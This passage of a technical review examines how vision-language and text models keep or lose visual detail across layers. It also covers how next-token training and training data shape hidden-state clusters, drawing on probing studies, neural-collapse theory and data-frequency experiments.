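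Compression is a weaker explanation for the middle layers' better features, because these layers reportedly also beat the last one in models without a strong dip. A last layer that has become too specialised for its training task would explain those cases more simply.

### Image information that text can read

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar rise and fall in image information in the values that attention computes from visual tokens. These values depend on the picture, unlike the fixed *v* vectors in a feed-forward network, and text tokens receive them through attention.

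Four of the six tasks used to test the values involve marking regions of a picture, and the other two involve matching points or objects between pictures. The table compares three sources of features for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, whose vision encoder is a fine-tuned version of SigLIP. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Projector output | Best value vectors | Original SigLIP |
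|---|---|---|---|
| Separate an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Find the same kind of object in several pictures | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Mark the region of a named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Mark the region a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match corresponding points in two pictures | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

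The original encoder scores higher than the projector's output on every task, so some detail becomes harder to read before the language model begins. The language model's layers recover part or all of the difference. But the middle column is a favourable estimate because it reports the best result from any attention head in any layer.

The values' performance on region tasks improved up to layers 14 and 15 of 28, then dropped steeply. On matching tasks, it improved in layers 7 to 10, then declined steadily. Liu, Kamath and colleagues suggest that later layers shift to producing text. But a value is a smaller vector that an attention head extracts from the hidden state, so a detail can disappear from the values and still be in the hidden state. This may explain why segmentation scores levelled off instead of collapsing when Wu, Kim and Akata probed the hidden states themselves.

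Some of the image information used in late layers is unhelpful. In LLaVA-OneVision, certain image keys are nearly the same for every picture. Stopping text from attending to these keys in the last ten layers raised the score on the hallucination test POPE from 78.1 to 81.2. Doing the same in early layers made the model significantly worse.

The researchers also compared the model's answers on the Art Style test with answers computed from the values. In this test, the model sees a reference picture and must say which of two others shares its style. To compute an answer, the researchers averaged each picture's values and chose the option whose average was most similar to the reference's. The answers from the values were right and the model's were wrong on 33.3% of the 234 questions, while the reverse happened on 6.0%. The model scored 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

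Some of the 33.3% is probably luck. Both methods were wrong on 12.9% of the questions. If the answers read from the values were random on those questions, they should have been right by chance on about as many others that the model missed. That would leave roughly 20% of the questions on which the values contained the answer but the model didn't give it. The gap was smaller on the other two tests, at 18.5% for judging which picture is most similar and 7.5% for matching points.

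### Lost, unread or overruled

A missing detail in an answer can have three causes, which call for different evidence:

| Cause | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Later layers cannot recover the detail | Strong probes fail, and retraining later layers doesn't help |
| Unread | Hidden states keep the detail, but the answer doesn't depend on it | A probe succeeds, but changing the detail leaves the answer the same |
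| Overruled | The detail supports the right word, but a familiar answer scores higher | Weakening support for the familiar answer lets the right word win |

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shows how much models can differ. It compares probes at three stages with the models' written answers on Pascal VOC, a set of labelled photographs. The numbers are percentages.

| Model | Probe on encoder | Probe on projector | Probe at response stage | Written answer |
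|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

In BLIP-2, much of the visual information is lost or hard to read by the response stage. In InstructBLIP, a probe can still read it easily at that stage, but the model's answers score 25 points lower than the probe. LLaVA-1.5's answers score nearly the same as the probe on this fairly easy task.

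Gaps are larger on harder visual tasks. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested open models on six tasks, including judging depth and matching points between pictures. The models often scored near chance, although their vision encoders did well. Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations at every layer and found accuracy similar to the encoder's, which is good evidence that the models had not lost the information.

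Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Tuning the language model helped most, so they concluded that it was the bottleneck. Because the language model has far more parameters than the other parts, this comparison alone would not show where the fault lies, but it is consistent with the probe results.

*From Perception to Integration* (2026) also tests whether visual tokens influence the model's output. The researchers trained probes to read simple properties from the average of an image's visual tokens at each layer. They also replaced the tokens' states with those from another image. In early and middle layers, this moved the scores towards the other image's answer more often than a control replacement did. By the last block tested, the effect was less consistent, although the probes could still read some properties. As in the PaliGemma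 copying tests, the text positions may already hold the visual information needed for the answer by then.

Citing earlier work, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the picture unless researchers repeat the test with the image removed. If a probe still predicts "yellow" for a banana without the image, the prediction comes from a learned association between bananas and yellow.

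### How many errors leave evidence unused

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often visual evidence goes unused. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 crowded photographs. For each wrong answer, it checks whether the visual tokens contained evidence for both the object and the correct attribute.

The probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's box. If the correct answer is "yellow", it calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow" at each layer, and a simple classifier combines the results. A similar probe tests for the object. Combining the attribute probe with the best object probe distinguished correct from incorrect object–attribute pairs with a score of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

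The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for false alarms, the researchers derived a lower bound. Let *μ* be the true share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence, and *P*₀ the share in which the probe finds none. They then add noise to the object and call the new share without detected evidence *P*ₙ. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does on the noisy pictures. This gives

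*P*₀ ≥ (1 − *μ*) *P*ₙ, and therefore *μ* ≥ 1 − *P*₀ / *P*ₙ

For LLaVA, *P*₀ is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies a *P*ₙ of about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The bound depends on the assumption, which can fail because noise can remove misleading cues as well as real evidence. For example, a probe might find "red" at a stop sign because of its shape, and noise would hide the shape too. *P*ₙ would then be too high, and so would the bound. The method also counts evidence as present even if the probe would also accept the model's wrong answer for the same object.

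Strengthening attention from text to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. The method also requires the object's location as an input, so in many of the "unused" cases the model may have failed to find the right object in a crowded scene.

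### When a familiar answer wins

Edited pictures can show whether a model's answer comes from the image or from what is usual for the object. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

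Small nonlinear probes at the last position often detected the right count. In 49.8% of the cases where the model wrongly gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer assigned the correct count more than 50% probability (62.5% for the 7B version). Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count.

Zhou and colleagues then copied the last position's state from the run on the edited picture into the run on the ordinary picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the score gap towards the edited picture's count. Copying middle-layer states had little effect. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223, with almost all of the increase occurring during attention. The shift reached 0.301 at the output.

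Attention in layer 27 moved the scores towards the right count, so this result does not show a late layer suppressing it. The shift of 0.301 is also small, multiplying the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. Copying the final state carries over the edit's whole effect on the gap, so the extra leg barely affected the model's choice. In most of these pairs, it seems more likely that the model made little use of the detail than that it used the detail but other information outweighed it.

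At the last layer, a model can still score an object's usual colour above the colour shown in the image. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten models on 493 objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They used the logit lens at the last position to compare the scores for the visible and usual colours. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visible colour typically began to score higher around layer 13 or 14 of 32, and it scored higher at the last layer for 91% of pictures. In InternVL2-8B, it began to score higher around layer 21, and it scored higher at the last layer for only 58%.

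They argue that the models encode the colour equally well whether they succeed or fail. They measured encoding by the distance between a model's hidden states for a blue banana and for an ordinary one. In most models this distance was about the same for successes and failures, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B it averaged 32.0 for successes and 26.8 for failures. Weaker encoding may have contributed to those failures, though there were only 33.

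Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the final score gap correlates with success much more strongly than encoding strength does (0.85 versus 0.20). This is nearly true by definition, because they count a success when the visible colour has the higher final score. The comparison also covers only two colours. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the whole vocabulary, so the model's next word was often neither colour.

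The best evidence that prior knowledge can override the picture comes from experiments that disable attention heads. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) identifies heads that promote the answer expected from prior knowledge. Disabling them changed 68% to 96% of the answers that followed prior knowledge, depending on the model, but few of those that followed the picture. This suggests that these models answer from the picture unless these heads steer them to the expected answer.

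Changing the text can have a similar effect. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested five models, first checking whether each could answer questions about the relevant visual evidence. Even when they answered all of these correctly, all five were less accurate on the final question if the wording strongly suggested a particular answer. Rewording the text to weaken that suggestion, while keeping the visual cues it mentioned, could change the answer.

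### Does training on text make models discard visual detail?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* that ordinary training leads models to neglect visual information. The training loss rewards only correct text, so in their view models keep what helps predict words and gradually discard the rest. In models built on Qwen2.5-7B, they found that visual tokens from the same image become more alike in deeper layers.

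Growing similarity between vectors is weak evidence that they have lost information, because vectors in a narrow cone can still encode different content. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues' probes could still decode the visual information at every layer.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) divides the information behind a prediction into parts that come only from vision, only from language, or from both. The vision-only part peaks in early layers and then fades, while the language-only part rises sharply in late layers. However, the vision-only information may have moved to the question tokens rather than disappeared.

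A model that answers in text can keep visual detail through its last layers. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) measures how well a trained probe can recover depth, the distance to each surface in the image, from visual tokens. In Molmo2-ER, a model with 36 layers, depth was easiest to recover near the end. After the model was trained further to control a robot, depth was harder to recover at every layer, and the gap between the two versions widened sharply over the last seven. How much visual detail the last layers lose therefore depends on what the model learns to do.

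Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. During one stage of training, they hid some visual tokens and rewarded the model for reconstructing those tokens' final representations. They report that the average over 17 benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 57.9 with a SigLIP 2 encoder and from 50.6 to 53.2 with CLIP. The gains were largest where small details matter. With CLIP, accuracy on questions about charts rose from 27.4% to 39.4%. Their method also lets visual tokens attend to each other in both directions and encodes their positions in two dimensions, so the new training target may not account for all of the improvement.

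Training on text may affect which visual details a model learns to use more than which ones it keeps. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models perform best when they can attach a visual target to a familiar word, and struggle to match shapes or regions that have no name. Teaching a model made-up names for such shapes helped by giving it another verbal shortcut, while fine-tuning it on the matching task improved its visual comparison without names.

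## Why next-token training groups hidden states by what comes next

In several text models, hidden states in late layers at the last position cluster by answer, although training rewards only correct next-token predictions. A theory first developed for image classifiers explains how such training can still group hidden states, and which states it groups together.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

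In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when an image classifier goes on training long after it labels every training image correctly. They called it neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties:

1. The last-layer vectors of all images in a class converge on the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
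3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest.

With *K* classes, the cosine similarity between any two class averages becomes −1/(*K* − 1). With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two, measured from the center, is 120 degrees, which gives a cosine of −0.5. The average for cars is then as far from the average for trucks as from the average for dogs, even though cars look more like trucks.

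A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each vocabulary entry, but it meets none of the four conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of dimensions, but LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 32,000 vocabulary entries and 4,096 dimensions. Classes should be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others. The same input should always have the same label, but the same words can precede different tokens. Training should continue well after the model reaches zero errors, but most language models pass over their data only a few times.

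Wu and Papyan tested how much of the pattern appears in 230 text models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for research, then grouped the last-layer vectors by the token that came next, which gave 29,233 classes.

Larger models and longer training made the groups tighter relative to the distances between them. There were too many class averages to all lie at equal angles, but they spread more evenly over the available directions. The model's predicted token more often matched the token with the nearest class average. The third property, alignment between output vectors and class averages, did not clearly improve as models grew.

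Most of these changes went along with better predictions on new text. To rule out model size as the cause, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Validation loss varied with how evenly the averages spread out and how often the two ways of choosing a token agreed, each of which accounted for about 49% of the variation. The tightness of the groups accounted for 19%, with a p-value of 0.0485, which is weak evidence because they tested seven measures.

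When hidden states are grouped by next token, the classes cannot all shrink to separate points, because different tokens can follow the same text. Over half of the TinyStories sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in only three-quarters of those. The model produces the same vector for these four words each time, so that vector belongs to the comma's class and to other classes.

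### From next-token counts to directions

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by grouping contexts by the full set of tokens that ever come next. A context is the whole sequence of tokens before a prediction. The argument has three main steps.

The first step collects repeated contexts. One of their small datasets contains the context "Lily wants to try the". The next word is "soup" half the time, "game" a quarter of the time and "movie" a quarter of the time. These three words are the context's support set, and every other word has a frequency of zero. If *π*(*j*) is the share of training examples with context *j*, *p*(*z* | *j*) the frequency of token *z* after it, and *q*(*z* | *j*) the probability the model gives that token, then

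loss = −Σ *π*(*j*) *p*(*z* | *j*) log *q*(*z* | *j*), summed over all contexts *j* and tokens *z*

The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. But softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so no finite scores reach this minimum. The model can always reduce the loss a little by further lowering the scores of tokens outside the support set.

In the second step, Zhao and colleagues assume that the network is flexible enough to give each context any last-layer vector. They can then ignore the layers and optimise the context vectors *H* directly, together with the output matrix *W*:

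minimise loss(*W H*) + (*λ*/2)(|*W*|² + |*H*|²)

Researchers call this the unconstrained features model. The second term penalises long vectors. Zhao and colleagues study what happens as *λ* shrinks to zero, as a stand-in for very long training without the penalty. They also assume that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries.

The third step looks at the scores, or logits, *L* = *W H*. As *λ* approaches zero, they split into two parts:

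*L* ≈ *F* + *R* · *M*, where *R* grows without limit

*F* encodes the token frequencies. The scores in *F* of two tokens *z* and *z*′ from the same support set differ by log(*p*(*z* | *j*) / *p*(*z*′ | *j*)), so softmax reproduces the ratio of their frequencies. These differences are finite, so *F* stays finite.

*M* gives all tokens in a support set the same score, at least 1 higher than the score of any token outside it. Among the matrices that meet these conditions, *M* is one that *W* and *H* can produce with the smallest total squared length. Frequencies don't appear in these conditions, so *M* depends only on the support sets.

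Because *R* keeps growing, *M* comes to determine the directions of the context vectors. If two contexts have the same support set, the conditions on *M* are identical for both, so swapping their columns gives an equally good solution. The function being minimized is convex, so the average of the original and swapped solutions is at least as good, and its two columns are equal. There is therefore an optimal solution in which the two context vectors converge on the same direction, even if their next-token frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

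### An example with four words

Zhao and colleagues approximate *M* by writing each support set as a list of ones and zeros and subtracting the list's average from each entry. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. Suppose the vocabulary is dog, cat, red and blue, and the training data contain four contexts, each with a support set of two words. The average of each list is then ½.

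| Context | Next tokens | Centred support vector (dog, cat, red, blue) | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog 90%, cat 10% | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1 |
| B | dog 50%, cat 50% | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1 |
| C | red, blue | (−½, −½, ½, ½) | −1 |
| D | dog, red | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0 |

Each vector has length 1, so the cosine between two of them is their inner product. For A and D, it is ¼ − ¼ − ¼ + ¼ = 0.

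The centred vectors are only an approximation in general, but Zhao and colleagues give a test that shows when they are exact. The test is to factorise the matrix of centred vectors, set all its singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) to 1, and check that every entry for a token outside the support set is negative. Here those entries are about −0.29 for A, B and C and −0.5 for D, so the test succeeds and the theory predicts exactly these cosines for the context vectors too.

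A and B can share a direction and still give different probabilities. For A, the score for "dog" must be higher than the score for "cat" by log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2. For B, the two scores must be equal. In the next table, we add these fixed differences to a growing multiple of the centred support vector.

| *R* | Scores for A | Scores for B | Probability of red or blue after A | Cosine between the two lists of scores |
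|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6, −0.6, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 18% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 3.6, 1.4, −2.5, −2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | 0.4% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 6.1, 3.9, −5, −5 | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 0.003% | 0.99 |

In every row, "dog" is nine times as probable as "cat" after A. But the difference of 2.2 between their scores contributes less and less to the overall direction, because the gap between these scores and those for "red" and "blue" keeps growing. A measure based on angles would eventually show A and B as the same, although a probe that measures the difference between the "dog" and "cat" scores could still distinguish A from B.

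The cosines of −1 and 0 are largely due to the tiny vocabulary. If the same support sets came from a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the centred vectors of A and C would be almost perpendicular, and those of A and D would have a cosine of about 0.5. In a realistic vocabulary, contexts that share no next tokens therefore have nearly perpendicular vectors rather than opposite ones, and each shared next token brings the vectors closer.

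### Tests on small transformers

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on transformers small enough to train almost to the minimum loss. One had four layers and a 104-word vocabulary, and was trained on about 3,050 examples. They took frequent five-word contexts from TinyStories and replaced some words with synonyms, which produced about 400 distinct contexts, many with the same support set. Training brought the loss to within roughly 0.0001 of its minimum.

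The cosines between last-layer vectors closely matched the predictions. Contexts with identical support sets formed blocks of nearly parallel vectors. For example, the vectors for "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" ended up close together. The scores of tokens within a support set recovered the right frequencies. Much of the final pattern appeared early in training, so at least some of it may not require an extremely low loss.

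Two contexts that differ only by a synonym share a support set, but they also share their meaning and most of their words, so a network could place them together for any of these reasons. A second test used 100 unmodified stories, a 12-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 128 tokens, and gave about 100,000 distinct six-token contexts. Contexts with the same support set again aligned, but the output vectors for words showed no visible structure.

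In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed the influence of the input more directly by training an eight-layer model to predict single characters after contexts of 1 to 16 characters. The broad pattern matched the support sets, but contexts that ended in the same characters stayed similar even when their support sets differed. They could not tell whether this happened because the network was too small or because the training had stalled. Either way, a real network does not have the complete freedom that the second step assumes.

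### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Support sets can also explain some groups that seem to be based on meaning. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) breaks the matrix of centred support vectors into its singular directions, which it calls concepts. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is...", the strongest direction separated plants from animals, and the second helped separate mammals from other animals. These categories followed from which organisms could complete which sentences, without anyone labelling them.

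The four-word example has two such directions. The stronger one, with a singular value of √3, separates dog and cat from red and blue. The weaker one, with a singular value of 1, separates dog and red from cat and blue. The weaker direction has no obvious meaning by itself, but the signs on the two directions together identify each word. Dog is positive on both, for example, while cat is positive on the first and negative on the second. In larger datasets, Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found single directions hard to interpret, but combinations of five to seven signs picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names.

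Strong directions also develop first. In a simplified model with a squared-error loss, the time a direction takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example, the weaker direction would take √3, or about 1.7, times as long as the stronger one. A two-layer transformer trained with the ordinary loss on the organism sentences followed a similar order. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but learned finer categories such as "lives in water" only between epochs 40 and 200.

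The method also found interpretable groups in GPT-2, which was trained on a far larger corpus. But the researchers could not compute GPT-2's support matrix, so they analysed its vectors instead and judged the groups by looking at the words in them. This shows that GPT-2's vectors contain meaningful groups, but not that support sets produced them. Ordinary k-means clustering can also find meaningful groups in the smaller datasets.

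### Semantic groups that fade during training

Long contexts rarely occur twice. Once every context is unique, each support set contains a single token, so contexts followed by different tokens have no next token in common. If those tokens are also equally common, the theory predicts ordinary neural collapse, in which a context that precedes "dog" is no closer to one that precedes "cat" than to one that precedes "red". Yet language models clearly place related contexts close together.

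*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines this puzzle with three artificial languages. In the simplest, an input consists of an arbitrary number, a shade and a variety of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the correct output is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight outputs. Each of the 800 examples has a different number, so no context repeats, and in the loss "red circle" and "red square" are just two different labels.

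The researchers trained transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 epochs. At intervals, they measured how similar the last-layer vectors were for every pair of inputs, and correlated these similarities with two patterns. In one, similarity depended on how many attributes the inputs shared. In the other, it depended only on whether the outputs were the same.

Early in training, by around epoch 30, red circles lay closer to red squares than to blue squares. For some models, the correlation with the shared-attribute pattern came close to 1. That correlation then declined, while the correlation with the output pattern kept rising. Both changes were strongest in larger models, so a lack of room to separate the outputs does not explain the early groups.

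Two inputs with the same output also share both attributes, which could have inflated the first correlation. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different outputs, and the semantic signal still rose and fell.

The other two languages were closer to real ones. In the first, the categories of the subject and verb determined the category of the object, and some categories were much more common than others. In the second, the relevant word depended on the sentence's tree structure. The semantic groups again appeared early and weakened later, but they faded less completely than before. In the tree-structured language, they were still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, especially in narrow models.

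A simple model suggests why the groups appear at all. It adds up one vector for each feature of the input, scales the sum to a fixed length and predicts the output. All red inputs share the vector for "red", so a training step on a red circle also moves every red square. With 100 examples per output, and under certain assumptions about the starting values, the first step moves a red circle towards the output vectors with these weights:

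- 201 for "red circle";
- 100 for each output with the same colour or shape;
- 0 for the rest.

Later in training, the model can use the unique numbers to separate individual inputs from their neighbours. If the sum is scaled to a fixed length and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the semantic groups disappear. Without that scaling, the semantic structure remains even at convergence. The proof for the early phase covers only one step of training, so the evidence for the full process, in which the groups form and then disappear, comes from simulations and the transformers.

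*Structure Before Collapse* is also the only one of these four studies to follow such groups from layer to layer. Grouping by output was generally strongest in the last layers. In the colour-and-shape language, semantic groups could persist in early and middle layers after they had faded from the last ones. In the other two languages, the upper layers often grouped states by both meaning and output. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis therefore reject a simple division between early layers that group by meaning and late layers that group by output.

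### Applying the theory to multimodal models

None of these studies tested a multimodal language model. In such a model's training data, a particular photograph followed by a particular question is nearly always unique, so its support set usually contains one token. The theory therefore implies fairly clearly that, with enough training, the last position's hidden states in the last layer should end up close together for all pictures whose next token is "dog", whatever the breed. Semantic groups, such as dogs near cats, could survive if training stops earlier.

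Answer clusters in late layers fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. Any state that produces "dog" must score highly against the output matrix's row for that word, so states with the same next token have something in common in any accurate model. Collapse also requires their remaining differences, such as breed, to become small in comparison. Researchers could test this by saving LLaVA-1.5 at several points in training and measuring how much the last-layer states for "dog" still vary by breed.

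Ordinary models are also far from meeting the conditions of the proofs. The 2024 derivation requires vectors to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries, but LLaVA-1.5-7B's have about an eighth as many. In one small experiment, Zhao and colleagues reduced the width to 64 dimensions for a vocabulary of 104, and the context vectors kept a similar arrangement, though the loss fell more slowly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that narrow models keep the strongest directions and drop the weakest, and a preliminary test on artificial data supports this. Large models are also trained mostly on new text instead of thousands of passes through a small dataset, so their training may end in a phase that the small transformers passed through quickly.

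The theory barely constrains the middle layers. It treats the last-layer vectors as free variables, so any earlier layers that produce them are equally consistent with the theory. It constrains visual tokens even less, because they normally have no labels and therefore no support sets.

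## Evidence that training data shape the groups at different depths

Support-set theory describes the last layer of small text models. Whether training data also shape the groups inside a model such as LLaVA involves three separate claims:

- The data affect how often the model answers correctly.
- The data affect how hidden states are arranged in the last layer.
- The data affect which groups form at each depth of a multimodal model.

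Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. If a model starts calling beagles "beagles" after training on more captions with that word, its hidden states may already have separated beagles from other dogs, and the training may have changed only how the model maps those states to words.

### Classes the training data rarely name

Training data have a large effect on image classification accuracy. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes occurs in LLaVA-1.5's training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 82.7% of pictures from classes that occur more than 10,000 times, but only 3.0% from classes that occur fewer than 10 times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76.

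Two checks count against the idea that rare classes are simply harder to recognise. The accuracy of LLaVA's own vision encoder, CLIP, did not correlate with how often the classes occur in LLaVA's data. After the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on ImageNet, where all classes are about equally common, the strong correlation disappeared.

Their standard test counts an answer as correct only if it contains the name of the class, so "dog" is marked wrong for a beagle. Part of the effect may therefore reflect which names the model tends to use, not what it can recognise. The probe results support this reading. Across all classes, the model answered correctly for 22.8% of pictures, while a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the last position was correct for 76.9%. For at least 54% of the pictures, the probe identified a class that the model did not name. These overall scores don't show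 how well the probe did on the rarest classes.

The probe result also suggests that last-layer states with the same next token do not all converge on one point, though they may still lie close together. Many of the 1,000 classes probably lead to the same first output word, and no probe could have told those classes apart if their states were identical.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the projector on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as the 85.2% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's output. The language model's weights had not changed, so the projector must have learned from the new data to represent each class in a form the language model could name. This would also have changed the images' hidden states in later layers, but we can't determine how from accuracy alone.

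Extra training data can improve classification even when they aren't written like a classification test. On a set of flower photographs, training on captions that mention the species raised accuracy from 5.9% to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for training on direct questions and answers.

### Objects that rarely appear together

Accuracy also depends on which things appear together in the training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

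PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) )

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that a caption contains the word *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that it contains both words. If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% if they were unrelated. If they occur together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Dividing by the separate probabilities prevents a pair from scoring low just because its words are rare.

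Qu and Xie calculated PMI from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each combining an object from an ImageNet class with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the object 14 percentage points more often for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

The reported correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy must be between averages over many pictures. CLIP is either right or wrong about a single picture, and a 14-point difference is too small to produce such a high correlation across individual pictures. The correlation shows a steady trend, but it doesn't show that PMI predicts individual answers well.

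The researchers also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, which produced a gap of 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited this way cut the gap to 1 point on new ones but hardly changed the trend for the generated pictures.

The pattern also appears in LLaVA. Qu and Xie trained a LLaVA-1.5-7B model with the LAION version of CLIP and calculated PMI from the words in each question and its answer. The accuracy gap was 15 points on questions about text in pictures, 15 points on open-ended questions about photographs, and 4 points on yes-or-no questions.

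The ordinary LLaVA-1.5, whose CLIP encoder OpenAI trained on private data, had similar gaps of 10 and 13 points on the first two kinds of question. Qu and Xie suggest that the same combinations of objects are rare in different collections of web images. But unusual combinations might also be harder for reasons unrelated to training data. Training two encoders on data that differ only in which objects appear together would help separate these explanations.

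They also report a bias towards "yes". Among questions whose correct answer was yes, LLaVA answered yes more often when the words in the question tend to occur together. A model without this bias would show the same pattern if it recognised familiar combinations better than unfamiliar ones, so the claim also needs to be tested on questions whose correct answer is no.

### Frequent classes in CLIP do not form clearly tighter groups

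Data that affect accuracy this much might also be expected to make frequent classes more compact in the last layer. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, tested this on the output vectors of CLIP models. Their main measure of compactness comes from research on neural collapse:

NC1 = trace(*Σ*_W *Σ*_B⁺) / *C*

*Σ*_W describes how images vary around their class average, *Σ*_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average, ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, and *C* is the number of classes. If two classes vary in only one direction, with a variance of 1 within classes and 4 between them, the score is ¼ / 2 = 0.125. The score approaches 0 as each class shrinks to a point.

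Class frequency correlated only weakly with most measures of the image vectors. In models trained on LAION data, image vectors even tended to vary more within frequent classes than within rare ones. Text vectors were the exception, with the names of frequent classes lying closer to one another than the names of rare classes.

CLIP's training objective may explain why the groups for frequent classes don't tighten. If two dog pictures have different captions, CLIP has to keep the pictures' representations apart to match each one with its own caption. Next-token training gives a model no such incentive when the next word is "dog" for both pictures. Another possible explanation is that classes that are frequent on the web include more varied pictures.

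By contrast, when Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier without any pictures from 50 of its classes, the weight vectors for those classes collapsed together. Training data can therefore strongly affect the final geometry, but the effect depends on the training objective.

CLIP's training data still matter despite the weak link with frequency, since the later co-occurrence study found that its accuracy depends on which concepts appear together in them. These measurements concern the vision side, and the groups may change again in LLaVA's projector and language model.

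### Groups at each layer of a small text model

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) measured groups at every layer while changing only the training data. They used artificial text and transformers with four layers and hidden states of 32 numbers.

Each training sequence had 50 tokens and combined a fact with a template. A fact was a fixed pair of tokens, one in the first half of the sequence and the other in the second. A template set the positions of the two tokens and how the filler tokens around them followed one another, much as the same statement can be phrased in different ways. There were 100 facts, 10 templates and three kinds of filler token.

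The researchers varied diversity, the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training. At a diversity of 0.1, each fact appeared in one template, and at 0.9 it appeared in nine. Each fact and each template occurred about equally often at every setting, so only their combinations changed.

They measured clusters in a version where the templates differed only in the positions of the fact's two tokens. For each of the 1,000 combinations of fact and template, they took 250 sequences and recorded the hidden state at the fact's first token. They reduced these states to 30 dimensions and calculated the silhouette score twice, once grouping the states by fact and once by template.

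The score for facts was higher at every layer. As diversity increased, the score for templates fell to about 0 or below, while the score for facts stayed roughly the same. Including combinations that the model had not seen in training made little difference. Because the researchers controlled the data, these results are good evidence that training on each fact in more templates made this small model's hidden states depend less on the template.

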